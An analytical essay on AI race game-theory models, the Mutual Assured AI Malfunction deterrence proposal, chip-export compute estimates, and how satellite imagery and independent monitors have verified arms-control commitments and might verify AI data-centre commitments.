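A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

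If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. Cutting its safety level by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005. But it would also add a 0.01 risk of disaster to the half of races the team would have won anyway, which is a loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

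If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win, while a weak team takes more risk because it wins only if its rival is even weaker.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, the team behind loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than the gap between them. With lower enmity, the team behind also benefits if the leader succeeds, so it won't cut its own safety as far. The leader's safety level is then the gap divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a limit of 1.

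The table gives the risk of disaster for two pairs of rivals, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |

Public information about each side's progress makes the close race far more dangerous and the lopsided one safe. According to the formulas for all possible pairs, which effect is larger on average depends on how hostile the rivals are and on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

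| Enmity | Maximum capability | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in both rows but also the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption in 2013, arguing that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their models with their rivals' released ones, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

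### When the leader can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version,

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores, exp is the exponential function, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes almost the same as the earlier one.

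When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners on safety, and two states that know they are close become more careful. With a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information makes the race more dangerous only when *m*, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure helps in the early stages of a new technology, when progress is hard to predict, and that secrecy is safer near the end of the race. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. The loser's precautions seem likely to matter for AI, since a developer that comes second may still release its model.

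The paper illustrates the model with four historical cases. Sputnik showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and the country hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. The missile gap is the paper's example of secrecy leading a rival to build more weapons. Most countries that are openly far behind the nuclear powers have stayed out of the race, and South Africa's secret bomb program did not start a race. These cases don't test the model, because there is only one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information. South Africa also fits loosely, because it wasn't racing a particular rival to build the bomb.

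### Seeing and responding

In these models, each side chooses its safety level only once, but real developers can watch each other and adjust, which makes information more valuable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger, current profits and the speed of safety research are all low, hold back if all three are high, and may do either in between. Holding back is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them.

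*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a race in which firms can stop and keep what they have already built, but always race until disaster if they have little faith in each other's rationality. Satellite images could help confirm that a rival had stopped building data centers, but not that it had stopped training models.

News of progress can also reach a rival through a safety warning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. This helped others fix the flaws, but it also told competitors what Anthropic could build. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a rival that speeds up after such a warning if it thinks the chance that the sender is at an advanced stage is at least

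u = (c + h − v₁) ÷ (v₂ − v₁).

Here *c* is the cost of speeding up and *h* is the extra risk now that the danger is confirmed. The value of catching up is v₂ if the sender is advanced and v₁ if it isn't. If *c* = 4, *h* = 2, v₂ = 10 and v₁ = 2, the threshold is 50%.

Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if lowering that risk is the sender's only reward, because a developer would stay silent if a warning wouldn't help. An outside monitor doesn't have the same reason to stay silent, because it can gain attention by publishing a rival's progress without suffering the consequences if someone else speeds up.

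Some evidence suggests that developers react quickly. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it started work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. But nobody has shown that Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) directly tested reactions to a rival by analyzing the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in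 only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment had no condition that hid the opponent's progress, so it can't show whether hiding it would have made players safer.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any state from seeking dominance. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to overpower its rivals, so they would have a strong reason to disrupt its project first. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

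The sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on other targets. States would tell each other in advance what could provoke these steps. They would also accept some inspection and build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. He expects this to take months, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, doubts this. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that such a project might move too fast, and that AI research becomes automated gradually, with no clear moment at which to act. The plan is also circular, because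 states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need the inspections to know when sabotage is justified.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but didn't stop them.

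Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what sabotage would have destroyed, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would help even if the rival continued, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. They also argue that the risk of escalation comes from the race itself, since states would be tempted to attack with or without an agreed framework. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that states could recognize the danger in time. The framework is an improvement only if it makes mistaken attacks rarer.

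### Could public data give the warning?

Large new sites are normally visible long before they open, so public data could give early notice of them. But an intelligence recursion could take place in a building that had served ordinary customers for years, with no visible change outside.

Jason Ross Arnold makes a broader version of this criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He thinks chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress because a better algorithm could matter more. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. An observer could also overestimate progress by seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was about to build superintelligence. An essay from West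 Point's Modern War Institute likewise questions the assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

As in a search for rare missile sites, most warnings could be false even if the monitoring system were fairly accurate. Suppose one in 100 large AI projects is a real attempt at dominance. If a warning sign appears in 80% of those and 5% of the others, only about 14% of the projects that show it are real attempts.

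A frightened government might attack anyway. If *A* is the cost of attacking, *L* is the loss if the rival succeeds, and *w* is the chance that the attack works, attacking seems worthwhile when the probability of a real attempt exceeds

A ÷ (w × L).

If the loss is 20 times the cost and the attack is certain to work, the threshold is 5%. A government following this rule would attack after every warning, even though about six in seven were false. This is why Arnold fears uncertainty would push both sides toward striking first.

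Public data may therefore be most useful for showing that a suspected project is innocent. Tenders and company announcements might have shown that Arnold's stockpile was for a cloud service. If such evidence cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, about 45% of warnings would be real. A warning would still be a poor reason to bomb a data center, but a much better reason to demand an explanation.

Another advantage of commercial images over spying inside a laboratory is that a photograph of a roof can't be used to steal a rival's secrets. Arnold points out that a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too, which may speed up the race.

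MIRI suggests moving the red lines to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Outsiders can observe these activities much better than research inside a laboratory. But MIRI's aim is to prevent advanced AI development altogether, and these earlier limits would also delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Compute estimates in the fight over chip exports

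Public estimates of AI compute are already part of a policy dispute. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December, as Feith recounts in a critical history of the policy. It issued a formal rule on the H200 in January 2026. At a House hearing that week, former White House official Matt Pottinger said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that the White House's top technology adviser defended the sales.

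Opponents of the sales had estimates showing a very large American lead. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the company's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Feith (2026) cited another of the institute's estimates in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much AI compute as the United States that year.

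These figures differ partly because they compare different things, such as one company's output with another's or with a whole country's. They all show a wide gap in production, but they aren't fully independent, and all come from people arguing for tighter controls.

The choice of baseline can change the message just as much. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales at the maximum of 890,000 chips would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 level. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the sales would equal 890,000 H100-equivalents, about 11 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's capacity, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The sales would add about 45% to that total.

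IAPS's 250% presumably compares the sales with the computing power that China would otherwise gain in 2026, while the 45% figure compares them with everything already installed. A critic of the sales could quote the higher figure and a supporter the lower one, using much the same evidence.

The size of the gap doesn't settle the policy either. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Institute for Progress treat the gap as an American advantage that chip exports would reduce. Someone who wanted to sell older chips could argue that the lead is large enough to survive the sales, and someone worried about safety could argue that it gives the United States time to slow down. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that the contest with China is a race worth running, and they object to the federal government's use of the idea of a race to justify removing restrictions on AI.

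Computing power is also only one measure of who is ahead. Two critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI capabilities, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. In the race models, competition intensifies as the gap narrows. The race would look lopsided to a government that measured chip production but close to one that compared released AI models.

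### How data centers differ from missiles

Data centers are fixed targets, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest are too big and hot to bury easily. But unlike a strike on a missile silo, which can destroy the weapon, a strike on a data center may leave copies of the model elsewhere. The strike would delay the owner most if chips were scarce.

Nuclear weapons also protect a country that waits, provided enough would survive an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

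V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π,

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance of destroying all the enemy's weapons first. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 when the chance of success is 90%, but 910 when it is 10%. The paper argues that an AI race has no such protection, because the winner would dominate everyone else and a country that waited could not retaliate.

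That conclusion depends on the winner's AI being able to neutralize nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that this would require several demanding technical conditions to be met. Otherwise, the loser would still have its nuclear deterrent, and waiting would be much less dangerous than it is in the model.

An AI lead can also change faster than a lead in missiles. China took years to build its silo fields, but permission to export 890,000 chips there could greatly increase its computing power much sooner. A spy could copy a model in far less time than it takes to build a missile force. A public estimate of who is ahead may therefore be out of date by the time a government acts on it.

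A visible lead can reassure or provoke, depending on what the weaker side can do about it. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, the weaker side can only cut safety or accept defeat, so a wide gap is calming. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognize that a state might instead attack to prevent a shift in power, but leave this out of their model. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that an American lead in powerful AI could tempt adversaries into preventive conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country such as Russia could be tempted in this way if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

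Critics of MAIM would rather reduce the temptation to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasizes resilience. In the earlier illustration, if protection cut an attack's chance of success from 100% to 25%, the threshold for attacking would rise from 5% to 20%, and a warning with a 14% chance of being right would no longer justify an attack.

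Hendrycks and Khoja object that heavily protected projects would be harder to inspect and would alarm rivals more. Their objection is strongest if the protection also hides what the project is doing. But backup power and spare equipment can make a data center harder to disable without making it harder to photograph.

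## Whether independent monitoring replaces formal agreements or leads to them

Inspecting a rival's AI projects would need an agreement, and so would any new limit on nuclear arsenals now that New START has expired. Independent monitors can start work without one. Their findings could replace an agreement, help states reach one, or delay one by making it seem unnecessary.

### Substitute, preparation or excuse

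Monitoring works best as a substitute where no treaty is possible. China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces, so nobody gave up a treaty when researchers began counting its silos. Outside monitoring needs no concessions or ratification, and a government can't end it by withdrawing. Remote monitoring can also support limits that have no legal force. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, but the US Senate never ratified it. Morić and Korda point out that both countries observed its terms until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence instead of inspectors. But the two governments first had to negotiate those limits.

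Monitoring could also help bring about a treaty. Governments are reluctant to limit what they can't count, and outsiders can show that a method works before any government commits to it. According to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, early spy satellites made verification possible once the two sides wanted a deal, but did not drive the political decision to negotiate.

Independent monitoring may delay stronger agreements if governments settle for limits they can already monitor. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*), and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which seismologists could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States conducted roughly two-thirds of its nuclear tests after signing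 it. Countries did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. The partial treaty may have reduced the pressure for a complete ban. But insisting on a complete ban might have produced no treaty at all, and open-air tests would have continued to spread fallout.

### Why states refuse checks that would reassure their rivals

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rivals seldom agree to stop building more weapons, even though both could save money and prove their honesty by letting the other inspect everything. An inspector looking for banned weapons may also learn about permitted ones, weak defenses or a leader's movements. A deal needs enough openness to expose cheating, but too much would tempt the other side to attack or to build weapons that exploit what it has learned.

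In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while the other watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and success is worth *G* to the state that arms. If an attempt fails, monitors detect it with probability *τ*. The value that a deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict is *S*, which is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward and later withdraw. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the state will comply if

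(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, because cheating becomes known if the attempt succeeds or monitors detect a failed attempt. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain. If *λ* is 20%, *G* is 35, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10, monitors must detect at least half of all failed attempts.

Suppose the watching state can detect only 30% on its own. Inspectors could raise this to 50%, but anything above 40% would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides, even though both would be better off with a deal.

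The naval treaties signed in Washington and London between the world wars fit this account. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspections to check how many ships there were or the size of their guns. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen, and the powers never agreed on limits on air forces.

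In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that handled both weapons concealment and Saddam Hussein's personal security. He had reason to worry about inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

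American and Soviet negotiators avoided the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

This theory explains which weapons states can limit better than it explains when they will agree. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the details of verification matter, and that they probably are not today. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the failed missile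 talks and the successful ones, so better inspection methods may explain only part of why the later talks succeeded.

### What cheap images change

Commercial images let states detect more without anyone's consent. In the numerical example, raising this kind of detection from 30% to 50% would allow a deal with no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think something similar happened with spy satellites. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but by 1972 satellites had improved enough for the United States and the Soviet Union to sign the first SALT agreements.

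The United States would gain less from independent monitoring because it already has better satellites than any company. The benefit is larger for countries without good satellites, and for legislators who must approve a treaty but can't see secret evidence. Publication may also leave states with less to lose from openness. Once anyone can buy a clear image of a missile base, its owner reveals little by showing a treaty partner the same view.

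The model gives some reason to think treaties are still useful even when monitoring is good. Monitoring lets a state see its rival's missiles, but only restraint by both sides can save the cost of matching them. A government could still use publicly available images as an excuse to avoid difficult talks, but it would go on paying for the arms race.

Better technology doesn't always help states reach agreements, though. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, recommends asking how much a technology improves monitoring without consent, whether states can show that they control the information collected, and how the technology affects concealment. Commercial satellites greatly improve monitoring, but the watched state can't control who buys the images or what else a buyer learns from them.

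Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the problem by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Independent monitors are also third parties, but they have no special access and usually publish what they find, so a state with sensitive sites would have little reason to let them in. Images taken from outside also do little to reveal weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods. If satellites raised the chance of detecting a violation from 5% to 10% but a deal required 50%, the two sides would still need inspectors and would still be afraid to admit them.

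Publicizing violations might help enforce agreements. NIPP (2026), a Virginia think tank skeptical of arms control, complains that American officials avoid calling out violations because they want to protect the negotiating process. Independent monitors make it harder for officials to stay silent, but they could also wreck a deal that the two governments might have repaired in private.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

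The best example of private monitoring preparing the way for a treaty comes from nuclear testing. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. By July American scientists were recording seismic data at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometers from the Soviet site. The US government was not a party to the agreement.

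The project depended on Soviet consent throughout. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985. When it resumed them in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during each test. The scientists could still record earthquakes and, later that year, chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons. They found that the region's hard rock carried seismic signals well, which strengthened the case that a ban on even small tests could be verified.

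The political effect was probably greater. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, and now American scientists were working near one of its most secret sites. In 1988 the two governments ran an experiment in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1990 they brought into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, with new verification measures.

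The private project was only one influence, since Gorbachev already wanted a test ban. An official international body, the Group of Scientific Experts, also spent two decades developing and testing methods that countries later used in the 1996 treaty. Daley cites its work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement.

### Landmines, safeguards and the cuts of 1991

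With landmines, the treaty came before the independent monitoring. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private groups, set up Landmine Monitor in 1998, the year after governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty requires members to report on their stocks and mined areas but did not create a permanent inspectorate. Landmine Monitor's researchers compare the official reports with news coverage, interviews and other evidence, and also cover countries outside the treaty. In 2013 Yemen admitted violating the treaty after journalists and Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind the Monitor, reported that its forces had laid mines in 2011.

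Private researchers largely take the place of an official inspectorate for the Mine Ban Treaty, but they rely on a rule that governments accepted, and they couldn't make governments keep accepting it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines open sources with a legal right of access. Göttsche and Glaser describe how satellite images help the agency plan inspections, detect changes at nuclear sites and check what governments have declared. If an image shows something unclear, inspectors may be able to visit and take samples. In North Korea, which expelled the inspectors in 2009, the agency can follow construction and signs of operation by satellite but can't confirm what is happening inside the buildings.

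Other remote methods might fill part of this gap. An IAEA study examined whether air samples collected over a wide area could reveal secret nuclear plants. It found that plutonium separation would be easier to detect than most other activities, and that centrifuge plants like Iran's would be the hardest to find. The agency's board would have to approve such sampling before inspectors could use it.

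Governments sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nuclear weapons from its surface ships and eliminate its short-range nuclear weapons on land. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The pledges were far quicker than negotiating a treaty, but neither included any verification.

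Outsiders can still check part of the result. Because US military planning and purchasing are so open, Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, are certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships. They think Russia probably did the same but are much less confident. Satellites can't see inside a ship's magazine, so this difference in confidence comes mainly from how much each government publishes.

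### Displaying weapons to satellites

Morić and Korda propose that the United States and Russia keep the New START limits and make their weapons easier for each other's satellites to count. The two governments would first resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their weapons. They would also notify each other of changes and promise not to interfere with satellites. Each side could then choose some of the other's weapons for satellites to photograph and set the time.

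| Weapon | What the host displays | What satellites and software do | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | An open silo, perhaps lit inside | Look for a missile and for loading equipment | Whether the object inside is a decoy |
| Missiles on submarines | Open hatches in port | Count the tubes and look for missiles | Whether a cover hides a missile |
| Bombers | Aircraft with codes painted on top | Count the aircraft, identify their type and read the codes | The weapons they would carry in war |
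| Missiles on trucks | Marked launchers outside their shelters | Compare the number with the declared total | Launchers on patrol or at undeclared sites |
| Warheads on a missile | The missile's front section without its cover | Count the reentry vehicles (the cones that hold warheads) | Whether each cone holds a nuclear warhead |
| Stored warheads | Bunkers with concrete blocks or radar reflectors outside | Look for signs that someone has moved them | The number inside, and small removals |

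AI would do much of the routine work. At an air base, for example, software would find and classify bombers in radar images. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a higher-resolution optical satellite to read the codes painted on the aircraft. At storage sites, software would compare radar images and alert analysts to disturbed ground.

Morić and Korda say it is unknown whether commercial satellite images are sharp enough to show reliably if an open silo contains a missile. Government satellites can take sharper images. An American one that President Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of at least 10 centimeters, about three times sharper than most commercial images. The host country could also make a loaded silo easier to tell from an empty one by painting the top of the missile or putting a radar reflector in the empty silo.

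Warheads are the hardest to verify. The two sides could assign a fixed number of warheads to each missile instead of counting them, but the real total could then be very different. If they assigned one warhead to each of 400 missiles that could carry three, the official count would be 400, but the true number could be as high as 1,200.

Morić and Korda write that remote checks could provide as much transparency as New START did, but elsewhere they expect a lower chance of detecting violations, at least at first. The more cautious view seems right, because no one has tried the whole system and it can't show whether an object is nuclear. Morić and Korda hope remote checks would build enough trust for some inspections to return, beginning with visits to sites where the host says there are no warheads.

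Private analysts could check much of the evidence, but the plan still needs both governments to agree to open silos and mark aircraft.

Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, prioritizes inspections. He proposes a binding treaty with data exchanges and visits to warhead storage sites. It would have either no numerical limits or higher ones than before, so that the United States could respond to China's buildup. Such a treaty would provide the information that outside monitors are least able to get, but it would be harder to negotiate because Russia has refused to admit inspectors.

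### Proving restraint without a partner

Patton and Podvig propose a method that one state could use alone, which they call demonstrative verification. In their example, a state with 300 silos pledges to keep missiles in no more than 100. It would prove this in five steps:

1. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos and makes a secret list of 200 that are empty.
2. It publishes a hash of each entry on the secret list. A hash is a code that hides the entry but later shows whether anyone has changed it.
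3. A day before each demonstration, a random number from a public source, such as a lottery, selects two entries. The state reveals both, and a second random choice picks one.
4. The state opens that silo during a live broadcast and leaves a marker beside it.
5. Commercial satellites photograph the marker, which confirms the location.

The state would repeat this every six months, so it would open only 20 silos in ten years.

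If the state secretly kept 150 missiles, 50 of the 200 silos on its list would be loaded. Each demonstration would then have a 25% chance of picking a loaded silo, and ten demonstrations over five years would have a 94% chance of picking at least one. The method is much weaker against small violations. With only ten extra missiles, the chance of picking a loaded silo over five years would be about 40%.

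A state could also cheat by listing 50 empty silos twice. Every entry would then name an empty silo. The plan calls for revealing two entries each time, partly to discourage this, but the chance that both would name the same silo is about one in 400. Patton and Podvig acknowledge that the chance is small. Revealing more entries from the same list over the years would raise the chance, but Patton and Podvig would let the state replace the list whenever it liked. The method therefore seems to need another safeguard, such as a cryptographic proof that no silo appears twice.

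One proposal is for China to use independent monitoring to show that most of its missile silos are empty in peacetime. In 2025, independent experts estimated that about 30 were loaded, well below the Pentagon's figure. China could pledge a ceiling on the number of loaded silos without revealing the exact number, and other countries would not have to sign anything. But this would work only if China wanted to reassure them.

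### Which AI commitments outsiders could check

The AI commitments easiest to check from outside concern large buildings and construction work.

| Commitment | What outsiders could check now | What would need access or private records |
|---|---|---|
| Pause construction at named sites | Earthmoving, new buildings and outdoor equipment | Installation of chips indoors |
| Build no new large data centers | Most large projects, once analysts know where to look | Small, disguised or unreported sites |
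| Keep each site below a power limit | Large violations at sites with visible cooling | Exact power use |
| Limit the total number of chips | Rough estimates from sales and trade data | Factory records and counts at each site |
| Declare or pause large training runs | Very little | Computing logs, inspectors or special chips |

A construction pause is the most promising option because analysts only need to notice change, which even free images can show. Negotiators would have to define the pause carefully, since a company could keep installing chips in a finished building without visible work outside.

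A power limit would need a wide margin for error, because about one in five of Epoch AI's estimates may be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Under a limit of 500 megawatts, an estimate of 600 would be weak evidence of a violation. Even if analysts accused only sites with estimates above 700, they might wrongly accuse about one in ten sites that were exactly at the limit.

Checking training runs would raise again the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because one data center may serve ordinary customers, companies' secret research and the military. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance. AI developers and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories. The records might also reveal how a company trains its models or how quickly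 a country could mobilize its chips.

Better outside monitoring could even make states less willing to share such records. Daley warns that a rival could combine them with satellite images, hiring data and power use to infer much more than the agreement required the state to reveal. A state that feared this would disclose less, and opponents of the agreement would use the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. He proposes monitoring tools that separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, but says it is still conjecture whether they would work against a hostile state.

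Most recent proposals give outside monitors a supporting role. The 2025 studies of AI verification by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart rely mainly on chip tracking, inspections, sensors and national intelligence. Morić and Korda leave formal counting to governments but want them to use commercial images that others can see. Patton and Podvig rely most on outsiders, because a state acting alone has no treaty partner to confirm that it has kept its word.

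Daley wants independent scientists to join AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies in short trials of what each monitoring method can detect and what secrets it reveals. He thinks unofficial groups could start before governments agree on anything, much as the seismologists did in 1986. For instance, a company could turn off the cooling fans at an unused building and see whether outside analysts could tell from satellite images that it was idle. Proving that a busy building wasn't being used to train a forbidden model would require access that only the company or its government could grant.
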